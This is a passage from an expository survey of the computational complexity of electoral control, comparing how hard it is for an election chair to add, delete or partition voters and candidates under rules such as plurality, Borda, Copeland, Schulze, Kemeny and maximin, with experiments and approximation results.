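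No voter has d as a favourite, so d can win a group only if the other candidates' points are spread evenly enough, which requires the chair to find an exact cover. For example, the chair can put the voters for the first three sets in a group with the two voters who give c four points and d two. These five voters give d ten points, while c and each element get eight. Since c wins the other group, c and d tie in the final, which counts as a success for the chair in the unique-winner model. If the chair uses the voter for {b1, b4, b7} instead of the one for {b1, b2, b3}, then b2 and b3 get 12 points each and d does not win the group.

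Which types of control the rule resists depends on the scoring scale. With only the scores 0 and 1, normalization never changes the winner, and the rule is the same as approval voting. Menton proves each result for a top score of 1, 2 or 4 and shows that it also holds for multiples of that score. All 20 resistances therefore hold for any top score divisible by four, such as 100.

The figure of 20 out of 22 slightly overstates the number of distinct problems a chair faces, because some types of control coincide under every rule. For example, destructive partition and run-off partition of candidates coincide in the unique-winner model with TE. Chavrimootoo and colleagues found 64 further coincidences in a study of seven rules, including Bucklin, fallback and normalized range voting.

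Menton leaves open whether any natural voting rule can resist all 22 types of control. An impossibility proof would first need a formal definition of "natural".

### When counting the votes is hard

All the rules above have winners that are quick to compute. Under some respected rules, finding the winner is itself a hard problem, and control is then hard for a different reason. The best-known examples are the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules:

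- The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking of all the candidates that disagrees least with the voters. Each voter who orders a pair of candidates differently from the ranking counts as one disagreement. The candidate at the top of the best ranking wins.
- The Young rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters deleted in order to beat or tie every rival head to head.
- The Dodgson rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed it in 1876.

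With three candidates, the calculation can be simple. In the Oakland school board election, the ranking Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo goes against only one majority, Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson. Every other ranking goes against a larger majority, so Hutchinson wins under the Kemeny rule. Hutchinson also wins under the Young rule, because he needs only 46 voters deleted, while Resnick needs at least 299 and Manigo at least 557. But with 20 candidates, there are about 2.4 quintillion rankings.

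Deciding whether some ranking has at most t disagreements is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed ranking by counting its disagreements. The same is true if the ranking must have c at the top. An algorithm can ask both questions for every possible t to find the fewest disagreements in any ranking and the fewest in a ranking with c at the top. Candidate c is a Kemeny winner if these two minimums are equal.

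This method is an example of *parallel access to NP*. The class of that name, written Θ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using the answers to one list of NP questions, where no question may depend on the answer to another. Finding the winner is complete for this class under all three rules, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that the same is true of deciding whether a candidate is the only winner.

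Even an announced result is hard to check. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, proved that deciding whether a given ranking is a best Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, in this case a better ranking.

### Control beyond NP

Checking whether a chair's plan works requires working out who wins the resulting election, so if the winner is hard to find, the plan is no longer a quickly checkable proof that the attack succeeds. Control of these elections therefore falls into a larger class, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ or NP^NP. In this class, every "yes" answer to a yes/no question has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check with the help of a solver for NP questions. Σ₂ᵖ contains Θ₂ᵖ, which contains NP, and researchers generally expect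 all three to be different.

Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, showed that every standard control problem for the three rules is in Σ₂ᵖ, whether the goal is constructive or destructive. They then proved that several problems are complete for the class:

| Rule | Problems proved complete for Σ₂ᵖ, all constructive |
|---|---|
| Kemeny | adding candidates; deleting candidates if the chair may delete only some of them; adding voters if ballots may leave candidates unranked |
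| Young | adding voters; deleting voters |
| Dodgson | adding candidates; deleting candidates |

The proofs rely on the problem of deciding, for a logical formula with two sets of variables, whether the first set can be given true or false values so that no values for the second set make the formula true. The chair's choice of candidates or voters corresponds to the values for the first set, and the chosen candidate wins only if no values for the second set then make the formula true.

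Fitzsimmons and colleagues conjecture that every standard control action for these rules is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but their completeness results all use the nonunique-winner model, and none covers a destructive goal. In 2021, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra wrote that the complexity of adding and deleting voters under the Kemeny rule with full rankings was still open.

They also used a general-purpose logic solver on the Kemeny problem of adding candidates, with real preference data. The solver finished 114 of 215 elections within one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. One election with seven candidates and two possible spoilers took about six minutes. Those nine can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so a simple program that tried every ranking would have been much faster. The failures are therefore better evidence that the problem was encoded inefficiently for the solver than that the elections were hard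 to control.

The difficulty of finding the winner gives a lower bound on the difficulty of destructive control. Suppose the definition allows a limit of k = 0, so that the chair cannot add or delete anyone. The chair then succeeds exactly when c already fails to win alone. Deciding this is as hard as deciding whether c is the only winner, because an algorithm for one problem solves the other by reversing its final answer. Both problems are hard for parallel access to NP. Destructive control by adding or deleting voters or candidates is therefore NP-hard under all three rules, including the two attacks that remain easy under fallback voting.

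This is poor protection, because the difficulty comes from counting the votes and would exist without any attack. Officials have to overcome it before they can announce a winner. If their software is fast enough for the elections they actually hold, the chair can use it to test possible attacks. Without such software, they cannot complete the election, and voters cannot check a result that somebody else announces.

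In a Kemeny election with only four voters, a chair who deletes voters has just 16 sets to consider, so choosing among them adds almost nothing to the work of finding the winner. The control problem is still complete for parallel access to NP, because finding a Kemeny winner is already that hard with four voters.

Hardness would give more protection if planning an attack were harder than finding the winner. The Σ₂ᵖ results for constructive control are evidence of such a gap, assuming that Σ₂ᵖ differs from the complexity class of finding the winner. Destructive control of these three rules has only been proven to be at least as hard as finding the winner.

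## What holds for every rule, and where the rules differ

The table collects the results for a destructive chair who adds or deletes voters or candidates. It includes one new rule, maximin, which scores each candidate by the number of voters who support them in their worst head-to-head contest. The candidate with the highest score wins.

| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
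|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | immune |
| Approval | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | immune |
| Borda | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Plurality | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
| k-approval and k-veto (fixed k) | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
| Bucklin | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
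| Fallback | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
| Normalized range | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
| Copeland, including Llull | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Maximin | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Schulze | resistant | resistant | open | unsettled |
| Ranked pairs | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |

The maximin results are in *Anyone But Them* (Yang and Wang, 2017), a study of chairs who want to keep several candidates from winning.

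Adding voters and deleting voters are classified the same way for every rule in the table. Most rules are easy to attack through either the voters or the candidates, but not both. Hemaspaandra and colleagues concluded that none of the first three rules they studied protects best against destructive control. For example, it is hard to find the right spoilers under plurality, but only Condorcet and approval voting ensure that removing c's opponents cannot make c lose.

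### When the lead is a sum

Much of the table follows from how each rule calculates c's lead over a rival. This is an interpretation, not a published theorem, but the part about easy attacks follows from the sorting method used for Borda.

That method finds the smallest successful attack on the voters if each voter contributes a fixed amount to c's lead, regardless of who else votes. It also finds the smallest successful attack on the candidates if each opponent contributes a fixed amount to c's lead, regardless of who else is running.

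Under plurality, k-approval, k-veto and normalized range voting, the lead is a sum over voters but not over opponents, because one candidate's withdrawal can change how much another's matters. Under Copeland voting, it is a sum over opponents but not over voters. Under Borda, it is a sum over both, so all four attacks are easy.

Approval voting also fits, because c's lead over a rival is a sum over voters that other candidates don't affect. A spoiler can therefore hurt c only if its own score catches up with c's. Condorcet voting has no scores, but c's pairwise margin over each rival behaves like a lead under approval voting, because it is also a sum over voters that no third candidate affects.

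The bundled voters that Kellerhals and colleagues studied are a further test. The destructive problem is easy when the bundles are separate and their effects on the lead add up, but hard when the bundles overlap and their effects do not add up.

An attack can still be easy when the lead is not a sum. Under maximin, each score is a minimum, yet deleting candidates is easy because each deletion is forced. In the six-voter election from the section on Copeland voting, all four candidates have a maximin score of two, and the chair wants d to overtake c. Only two voters prefer d to f, so d cannot score more than two while f is running. Deleting a candidate never lowers anyone else's score, so c will keep at least two points. The chair therefore has to delete f, after which d wins with three points to c's two. In larger elections, one forced deletion may raise c's score and force another, but the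 chair can work through these deletions quickly.

Bucklin and fallback voting are also only partly covered. At a fixed stage of the count, each candidate's total is a sum over voters, but the chair must also track who has a majority.

When a lead is neither kind of sum, as under the Schulze method and ranked pairs, a hardness result needs its own proof. The interpretation therefore does not resolve the open Schulze cases. It does not cover partitions either, because Borda and Copeland leads are both sums over opponents, yet in the unique-winner model with ties-promote, partitioning the candidates to stop c is NP-complete under Borda and easy under Copeland.

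### Running an attack backwards

Some relations between types of control hold for every voting rule. Hemaspaandra and colleagues list four dualities:

| A rule is susceptible to constructive control by | exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by |
|---|---|
| adding candidates | deleting candidates |
| deleting candidates | adding candidates |
| adding voters | deleting voters |
| deleting voters | adding voters |

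To see why, suppose that adding three voters turns c from a loser into the only winner. If those three voters are registered from the start, c is the only winner, and deleting them stops c from winning alone. The other cases work the same way. This is why Condorcet and approval voting, which are immune to constructive control by adding candidates, are also immune to destructive control by deleting candidates.

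The dualities concern whether an attack can ever work, not how hard it is to plan. Under approval voting, deleting voters to stop someone is easy, but adding voters to elect someone is NP-complete because the constructive chair has to find the right group in a large pool. The destructive chair starts after that group has registered and doesn't have to identify it, since deleting other voters may also work.

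A similar argument shows that spoilers are a threat under almost any rule. In an election with two candidates, at least one is not the sole winner. Call that candidate d. If the rule always elects a candidate who runs unopposed, d would be the sole winner without the other candidate, and adding that candidate prevents this. Every such rule is therefore susceptible to destructive control by adding candidates, including every rule in the table.

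Under such rules, if splitting the voters into two groups can stop a candidate c from winning alone, deleting voters can too. If no deletion could stop c, then c would win alone in both groups of every split, because each group is what remains after deleting the other. Candidate c would then face no opponent in the final.

### Stopping c by helping a rival

*Control in Computational Social Choice* tabulates results for plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Schulze voting, and in no case is the destructive problem harder than the constructive one. For many attacks, this is because if a rule always elects somebody, the chair can solve the destructive problem by checking, for each rival in turn, whether the attack can bring that rival to at least a tie for first place.

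If the chair adds candidates, the successful rival may come from the pool. The constructive problem covers only candidates already on the ballot, so the chair has to add that rival first and reduce the limit on additions by one.

The argument fails if the attack can leave the election without a winner. This is common under Condorcet voting and can also happen under plurality when the chair splits the voters. Take the earlier plurality election in which c has eleven supporters, a has seven and b has four, and suppose the supporters of a and b all rank c second. Under ties-eliminate, the chair can stop c only by forcing a tie in both groups, which leaves no winner. No split lets a or b win or tie for first. The chair must therefore also check whether the attack can leave no winner.

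The argument also depends on how ties are treated. It works if the destructive chair is satisfied with a tie and the constructive problem counts a tie for first as success. It does not work in the nonunique-winner model, where c must not even share first place. Asking whether a rival can be the only winner is not enough, because c may lose when a and b tie ahead of c. Asking whether a rival can at least tie for first does not help either, because that rival might be tied with c.

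When the chair can delete candidates, a destructive chair may not delete c, but a constructive chair who wants to elect a rival may. Suppose c and d are the only candidates and every voter prefers c. A constructive chair can elect d by deleting c, but a destructive chair can only delete d, which leaves c as the winner.

An artificial rule shows how large this difference can be. It gives a special role to a candidate named Max:

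- If Max is not running, all the candidates win.
- If Max is running, Max is the only winner, unless every voter ranks exactly one candidate above Max. In that case everyone except Max wins.

If a tie counts as success, a constructive chair who may delete at least one candidate can always succeed. To elect anyone other than Max, the chair deletes Max. If Max is not already winning, the chair can elect Max by deleting a candidate whom some voter ranks above Max. That voter then ranks nobody above Max, so Max wins.

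A destructive chair who wants to stop Max has to delete other candidates until every voter ranks exactly one remaining candidate above Max. This is an exact cover problem. Each element becomes a voter and each set becomes a candidate, and the candidates a voter ranks above Max are those whose sets contain the voter's element. The sets of the remaining candidates must then cover every element exactly once. The destructive problem is therefore NP-complete, although the answer to the constructive question is always yes.

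Hemaspaandra and colleagues state that if P ≠ NP, a voting rule that always elects somebody cannot resist a destructive attack when the constructive version of that attack, with ties counted as success, is easy. For attacks that delete candidates, this holds only if the chair in the constructive version is also forbidden to delete c, the candidate the destructive attack tries to defeat.

### Two partitions, one problem

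For a destructive chair, the difference between partition and run-off partition of candidates usually doesn't matter. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* proves that under ties-promote, in the nonunique-winner model, both attacks succeed exactly when this condition holds:

> There is a set S of candidates, including c, such that c is not among the winners when only the members of S run.

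If such a set S exists, the chair can hold c's preliminary round among the candidates in S, which eliminates c. The remaining candidates go straight to the final in an ordinary partition and form the second group in a run-off partition. Conversely, if some partition makes c lose, c must have lost either a preliminary round or the final, and the candidates in that round form S. Under every voting rule, the two attacks therefore succeed in exactly the same elections.

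Under ties-eliminate, the condition is that c is not the *only* winner when the members of S run, since a tie in the preliminary round is enough to eliminate c. The winner model makes no difference, because c can always be eliminated before the final. Two kinds of partition and two winner models therefore give four types of control with the same condition, which form six identical pairs. The ties-promote pair brings the total to seven.

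The proof does not cover ties-promote in the unique-winner model, where a tie stops c only in the final. The two kinds of partition can then give different answers, as they do in the three-voter election in the section on Borda.

Looking for S is also the same as asking whether the chair could stop c from winning by deleting any number of opponents, so a fast algorithm for deleting candidates also solves these partition problems. The reverse doesn't hold under ranked pairs, where partitioning the candidates is easy but deleting them is NP-hard. The difference comes from the limit on deletions, because without one the chair can delete everyone except c and a rival who beats c head to head.

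It also follows that if a chair can stop c by partitioning the candidates under ties-promote, the chair can do so under ties-eliminate, so promoting ties is never worse for c in these attacks. When the chair partitions the voters, either convention can be safer for c, as the plurality examples showed.

Researchers overlooked these identities for years. The 2009 proof for Copeland voting included the conditions but not the observation that two of the problems were the same. Other papers proved results for each attack separately. Carleton and colleagues compare this to classifying problems first for NP and then for the complement of its complement, without noticing that they are the same class.

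### How many types of control are different?

The 44 standard types of control form 946 pairs, but most cannot be identical because their inputs differ. For example, the input for deleting voters includes a limit k, while the input for partitioning them does not. Carleton and colleagues examined the remaining 322 pairs and proved that only the seven known pairs are identical under every rule whose votes are rankings.

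Individual rules can have more. In June 2026, Chavrimootoo and colleagues extended the comparison to seven more rules:

| Rule | Identical pairs beyond the seven |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 |
| Veto | 1 |
| Approval | 14 |
| Copeland (α = 0.5) | 9 |
| Llull | 9 |
| Schulze | 9 |
| Ranked pairs | 55 |
| Bucklin, fallback, normalized range | 0 |

The extra pair under veto is destructive partition of voters with ties-eliminate, which always works when there are three or more candidates. The answer is the same in both winner models.

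The 64 new identities in the 2026 paper are for Schulze and ranked pairs. The authors credit the 18 for Copeland and Llull to the 2009 proof. They also found 1,901 separations, which are pairs that give different answers in at least one election. More than half follow from general theorems. For others, a computer program searched for an example election and a separately written program checked it.

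Ranked pairs has so many identities because it never produces a tie. The two winner models therefore always agree, and so do the two conventions for tied first rounds. The converse has also been proved for adding or deleting voters or candidates: if a rule can produce several winners, the two winner models give different answers in some election.

In the unique-winner model, a chair can stop c from winning by partitioning the candidates exactly when c is not the Condorcet winner. This test applies to both Schulze and Copeland voting, and all the Schulze identities follow from it. Under ties-promote, the harder case is when nobody beats c but some candidate q ties with c. The chair then puts everyone except q in c's preliminary round. Anyone who shares first place with c in that round must tie with c head to head. All of c's opponents in the final therefore tie with c, so c cannot win it alone.

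The attack is therefore easy to plan in the unique-winner model too, which Menton and Singh's result did not cover.

Chavrimootoo and colleagues also proved that a constructive type is never identical to a destructive one, whatever the voting rule. The two give different answers for an election with one candidate and one voter in which the chair has nobody to add and may not delete anyone. If the candidate wins, the constructive answer is yes and the destructive answer is no, and the answers are reversed if the candidate does not win. The same argument applies to partitions, because the candidate wins either after every possible split or after none.

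A stronger result holds for voting rules that meet one mild condition. There must be a ballot that makes a candidate the only winner when it is the only ballot cast, whether the candidate runs alone or against one opponent. Then, for every comparable pair of attacks with opposite goals, some elections allow only the constructive attack and others allow only the destructive one. This theorem settles 172 of the 322 pairs. The exact relationship remains open for nine pairs, all under Copeland, Llull or Schulze voting.

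Two control problems can be separated without one being harder than the other. Under plurality, for example, adding voters and deleting voters are different problems, but simple greedy algorithms solve both.

### Knowing that an attack exists and finding it

A control problem is the yes/no question of whether the chair can succeed, but the chair also needs a plan. For most attacks, a fast way to answer that question is enough to find a plan.

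The chair can find which voters to delete using a program that only answers yes or no. Suppose the answer is yes when the chair asks whether deleting ten voters can stop c from winning. The chair then picks a voter and asks whether nine more deletions would be enough if that voter were gone. If so, the chair deletes the voter. Otherwise the chair keeps the voter and moves on to the next. With 1,000 voters, this takes at most 1,001 questions. To find a smallest attack, the chair can first ask about one deletion, then two, and so on until the answer is yes.

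*Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* shows that this method works for adding or deleting voters or candidates, under every voting rule and for both goals. It works even when counting the votes is a hard problem, because the chair never has to work out who wins.

In the nonunique-winner model used there, a version of the method works for destructive control by partition of candidates. The chair removes one opponent and checks whether some partition would still stop c. If so, the chair leaves that opponent out and continues until no more can be removed. Candidate c loses against the remaining opponents, so the chair puts them in a preliminary round with c.

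For a destructive chair, partition of voters is the only standard action for which it can be easy to tell whether an attack can succeed but hard to find a successful plan. Every voter takes part in the final, so the chair cannot simply remove one from the problem and ask about the rest. For a constructive chair, the same gap can arise with all three kinds of partition. If P differs from NP ∩ coNP, then for each of these attacks there is a rule with quickly computable winners under which the yes/no question is easy but no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a successful plan. NP ∩ coNP is the class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that are quick to check, and it does differ from P if factoring large integers is hard.

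The proof uses a 1976 result by Borodin and Demers. Under the same assumption, some logical formulas are easy to recognise as satisfiable, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find satisfying values for all of them. The proof turns these formulas into elections.

For constructive run-off partition, the names of two main candidates encode a formula. Each variable has two more candidates, one for "true" and one for "false". The chair's favourite can win only by first winning a group that contains one candidate for each variable, chosen so that their values satisfy the formula. The second main candidate wins the other group, which contains the opposite values, and then loses the final. The chair can tell at once that a successful partition exists, but to find it, the chair must find values that satisfy the formula.

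These rules are artificial. Papers that prove an attack easy under a specific rule almost always do so with an algorithm that also finds the plan.

### Stopping several candidates at once

Yang and Wang studied destructive control against a list of targets under Borda, Copeland and maximin voting. The chair wants none of the targets to have any chance of winning, but is not allowed to delete them. For example, a chair may want to keep out everyone who supports a certain policy, or a candidate's supporters with little money might concentrate on the two or three strongest opponents. If several candidates tie, a fixed order, a random draw among them or a randomly chosen voter decides the winner.

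| Action | Borda | Copeland | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting voters | easy for a fixed number of targets | NP-hard even for one target | NP-hard even for one target |
| Adding candidates | easy for a fixed number of targets | easy for a fixed number of targets | easy for a fixed number of targets |
| Deleting candidates | easy for a fixed number of targets | easy for a fixed number of targets | easy for any number of targets |

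If the number of targets can grow with the election, every problem in the table is NP-hard except deleting candidates under maximin.

For attacks on voters, stopping one target is the ordinary destructive problem, and stopping everyone except p is the constructive problem, because p must then win. Making a chosen candidate win by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard under all three rules, so stopping an unlimited number of targets is also NP-hard. The two problems are less closely related for attacks on candidates, because a spoiler could win instead of p, and the chair is not allowed to delete p's opponents, who are all targets.

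Under Borda, the chair chooses a candidate q to finish ahead of all the targets. Deleting a voter may help q against one target but hurt q against another, so the chair can no longer just sort the voters. Yang and Wang's algorithm goes through the voters one at a time and records every combination of leads that the targets could have over q. With ten candidates and 100 voters, each lead lies between −900 and 900. That gives 1,801 possible values for one target, about 3.2 million combinations for two and 5.8 billion for three. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of targets, but the exponent grows with that number.

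Attacks on candidates under Copeland scale better. A spoiler can beat, tie with or lose to q and each target, so there are at most 27 types of spoiler for two targets and 729 for five. Only the number of spoilers of each type matters, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of targets.

Under maximin, the argument about forced deletions works for any number of targets. If q does too badly against some opponent to overtake even one target, the chair must delete that opponent. If the opponent is also a target, the chair cannot delete it and has to try another q.

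All these results hold for all three ways of breaking ties. Yang and Wang also designed an artificial tie-breaking method that makes deleting candidates under maximin NP-hard, even with one target. In certain elections, the method makes the first of two tied candidates win if the other tied candidates represent an exact cover, and makes the second win if they do not. The chair then has to delete candidates so that the right group ties for first place.

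## Whether computational hardness protects an election

A proof that a voting rule resists an attack shows that no efficient method can plan the attack in every election, unless P = NP. A chair only has to plan it for one election, and the proof gives no reason to think that this election is one of the hard ones. An extreme case is the hybrid rule that chooses a voting method by the candidates' names. It inherits plurality's resistance to adding candidates, yet when five candidates have random numbers as names, it uses plurality in only about one election in 243.

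The chair may also accept less than the definitions require, such as a plan that makes more changes than necessary or a program that usually works. Real elections are often smaller and more orderly than the ones in the proofs.

### Experiments

Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend reported the first experiments on NP-hard control problems in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*. They generated random elections in which the number of candidates and the number of voters were each 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. For each of the 36 combinations, they created 500 elections and gave a program ten minutes to find an attack on each one.

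The experiments used two models of how people vote. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of the candidates. Under the Two Mainstreams model, the computer first draws two rankings to represent the main camps in society. Each voter then has an equal chance of holding the first camp's ranking, holding the second's, or voting at random.

The program first checks whether c would have a majority of first choices even with every possible candidate running. If so, no change to the candidates can stop c. Otherwise, it tries sets of candidates in a promising order, starting with the spoilers whom the most voters prefer to c when adding candidates, and with the rivals whom the fewest voters prefer to c when deleting them.

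The table combines the counts for destructive control under plurality. Each row covers 9,000 elections, and the figures are percentages.

| Action | Votes | Candidates | Plan found | Shown impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | impartial culture | 4 to 16 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Adding candidates | impartial culture | 32 to 128 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Adding candidates | Two Mainstreams | 4 to 16 | 56.7 | 41.1 | 2.2 |
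| Adding candidates | Two Mainstreams | 32 to 128 | 52.6 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| Deleting candidates | impartial culture | 4 to 16 | 69.8 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Deleting candidates | impartial culture | 32 to 128 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Deleting candidates | Two Mainstreams | 4 to 16 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| Deleting candidates | Two Mainstreams | 32 to 128 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 69.4 |

With up to 16 candidates, the program determined in almost every election whether a successful plan existed. In larger elections it still found many successful plans. At every size, it took on average under 17 seconds to find a plan for adding candidates and under 2 minutes 20 seconds to find one for deleting them.

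Showing that an attack is impossible takes much longer, because the program has to try every permitted set unless c has a majority. So the time-outs include both impossible attacks and possible ones that the program did not find in time. For adding candidates, most time-outs were probably impossible attacks, since the share of elections with a successful plan is almost the same in the small and large elections.

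The results for deleting candidates in the Two Mainstreams model are less clear. The program found a plan in 40% of elections with 16 candidates, 28% with 32, 15% with 64 and 7% with 128. Either successful attacks become rarer as the number of candidates grows, or the search misses more of them. This is the only plurality result on adding or deleting candidates in which hardness may have protected c.

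The results for Bucklin and fallback voting are similar. Depending on the rule and the model, 6% to 14% of elections timed out when the chair added candidates, and 7% to 22% when the chair deleted them. For splitting the voters under ties-promote, a problem nobody had classified as easy or hard for Bucklin, Rothe and Schend settled about 97% of Bucklin elections under impartial culture. The same attack is NP-hard under fallback voting, but only 6% of elections timed out. Rothe and Schend suggest that the elections in the hardness proofs are so intricate that random votes are unlikely to produce anything like them.

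The experiment may overstate how easy the attacks would be in practice. Under impartial culture, all candidates are about equally popular. With 128 voters and 16 candidates, each candidate is the first choice of eight voters on average, so c's lead is usually small. It is also unclear from the description how the researchers chose c. If c was not always the sole winner to begin with, some of the successes needed no attack.

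The limit on changes is also unclear. The paper gives it as a third of the number of voters, but it must have been larger for attacks on candidates in small electorates. With four voters, that limit would allow only one change, and a program that only had to try deleting each of 31 rivals in turn would finish in less than ten minutes.

Other features suggest that control may be easier in practice. The program was written in a general-purpose mathematical language, ran on a desktop computer, and tried sets one after another without using the structure of plurality scores to rule out groups of plans, so a determined chair could do better. The results also lacked the "phase transition" seen in the hardest computational problems, where the answers switch abruptly from mostly yes to mostly no and the difficult cases cluster around the switch.

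Random votes are a poor substitute for real ones. The experiment on Kemeny elections described earlier used real preference data, but it had a constructive goal. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) nevertheless summarises the experimental literature as evidence that many hard election problems can often be solved quickly on practical instances.

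### Approximation

A chair who could stop c from winning by deleting three candidates may be willing to delete six. An approximation algorithm would be useful to such a chair. It runs in polynomial time, finds a successful plan whenever one exists, and guarantees that the plan's size is within a certain factor of the smallest possible.

Some NP-hard problems have good approximation algorithms. One for Vertex Cover, the edge-covering problem from the section on Copeland voting, repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its endpoints to the cover. Every cover must contain at least one endpoint of each picked edge, so the result is at most twice the size of the smallest cover.

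In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Huy Vu Bui, Michael Chavrimootoo and two co-authors prove that, unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for any of the NP-hard destructive problems under plurality, whatever the approximation factor. They credit a 2007 master's thesis by Brelsford with the result for adding candidates. Their results also cover elections with weighted votes.

For partitions, the original problem sets no limit on the size of the groups, so any successful split is a full solution. An algorithm that always found an "approximate" split would therefore solve the NP-hard problem exactly.

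For deleting candidates, the proof uses the plurality election built from Hitting Set. In the example with 43 voters, c faces w, b1, b2 and b3, so the chair can delete any of 16 sets of rivals, including the empty set. Only deleting exactly b1 and b3 stops c from winning. A higher limit on deletions does not help the chair, because c wins again if the chair deletes anyone else as well. In larger elections of this kind, every successful plan leaves w and a small hitting set on the ballot, so finding any successful plan is as hard as finding the smallest one.

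A constructive chair can always make the chosen candidate win by deleting every rival, so an algorithm that does only this counts as an approximation algorithm. Its guarantee is very weak, since with 20 candidates it may delete 19 when one deletion would have been enough. The same method fails for a destructive chair, because deleting every rival of c, the candidate the chair wants to lose, leaves c unopposed.

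Bui and colleagues leave other rules to future work, and their argument does not extend to every resistant attack. For example, under Copeland, Schulze or ranked pairs voting, if some voter ranks a rival first, the chair can delete every other voter, and that rival becomes the Condorcet winner and wins. A successful plan is therefore easy to find, but it may involve far more deletions than necessary. In the 14-voter Copeland election built from an exact cover problem, this plan deletes 13 voters when three are enough.

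Inapproximability strengthens plurality's resistance, but it does not answer the original objection because it is also a worst-case result. Elections in which no approximation works may be as unusual as those in which no exact method works.

### Measuring hardness by more than size

An election can have many voters but few candidates. Parameterized complexity accounts for such differences by measuring a problem by both its total size s and a parameter k. In control problems, k is usually the number of candidates, voters or permitted changes.

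Fixed-parameter tractability, which requires a running time of f(k) · p(s) with a polynomial p that does not depend on k, is a stronger condition than being easy for each fixed k. A chair who may delete k of 1,000 voters can try every set of k, but the number of sets rises from about 166 million for k = 3 to about 2.6 × 10²³ for k = 10. An algorithm that took 2ᵏ · s³ steps would need about 10¹² steps for k = 10 and s = 1,000. (With k = 100 it would be hopeless too.)

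The W classes contain problems that probably have no fixed-parameter algorithm. A standard example in W[1] is Clique, which asks whether a network contains k people who all know one another. A standard example in W[2] is Dominating Set, which asks whether a network contains k people such that everyone else knows at least one of them. A control problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard if every problem in that class reduces to it with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], which researchers consider very unlikely.

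Sometimes the most useful parameter is a less obvious one, such as a proposal's position in the voting order. Yang studied the amendment procedure, which many parliaments use. It puts the proposals in a fixed order and compares the current winner with the next proposal in each round. Suppose an attacker wants to stop proposal c from winning by adding voters. If c comes first, it wins only by beating every other proposal head to head, so stopping it is as easy as under Condorcet voting. If other proposals come before c, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of those proposals.

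### Few candidates

Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs voting all resist destructive control by adding or deleting voters, but these problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. The proofs use Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 theorem that an algorithm can quickly decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution when the number of unknowns is fixed.

With four candidates there are only 24 possible rankings, even if millions of people vote. A chair who deletes voters therefore has 24 unknowns, the number of voters to delete for each ranking. Under Copeland voting, each of the six head-to-head contests can end in a win, a loss or a tie, so there are 729 possible patterns of results, and each pattern determines the winners. For each pattern in which c does not win, the chair checks whether deleting at most k voters can produce it by solving a system of linear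 inequalities.

The Schulze method is more difficult because the winner depends on the sizes of the margins, and the number of possible margins grows with the number of voters. Hemaspaandra and colleagues solved this by listing possible reasons for a result instead of margins. If the chair wants rival d to defeat c, a reason consists of a strong path from d to c and one weak link on every path from c to d. The program checks whether some set of deletions would make each weak link smaller than every link on the strong path.

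With four candidates, c has three possible rivals, and five paths lead from each rival to c. Five paths also lead back from c to the rival, of which one has a single link, two have two links and two have three. There are therefore 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to choose one weak link on each path back, which makes 3 × 5 × 36 = 540 possible reasons for c's defeat, however many people vote. A different list of reasons works for ranked pairs.

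Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the resistance of both rules "quite fragile". This seems fair for elections with three or four serious candidates. For ten candidates, the methods are only a proof of principle, since there are about 3.6 million possible rankings and, under Copeland, roughly 3 × 10²¹ possible patterns of pairwise results.

### Few voters, and candidates who come in groups

Under every rule that Chen and colleagues studied, a destructive chair can plan ordinary attacks that add or delete candidates when few people vote. Under plurality, this problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of voters. Under the other rules, it is either fixed-parameter tractable in the same sense or solvable in polynomial time.

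Bundles of candidates can make these attacks hard again, a problem that researchers call combinatorial control. Deleting bundles can be hard even with a single voter. Take a veto election in which the voter ranks the candidates

z, A, B, D, c, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Only the last-ranked candidate gets a veto, so everyone else wins. To make c lose, the chair has to remove all four candidates ranked below c, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Deleting A also removes 1 and 2, deleting B removes 3 and 4, and deleting D removes 2 and 3. Deleting any other candidate removes no one else. With two deletions, the chair must choose A and B, the only pair that removes all four. In general, the chair has to cover a large set with as few smaller sets as possible, which is an NP-hard problem.

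Chen and colleagues obtained these results for destructive control in the nonunique-winner model:

| Rule | Adding bundles of candidates | Deleting bundles of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | fixed-parameter tractable | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Veto | fixed-parameter tractable | NP-hard with 1 voter |
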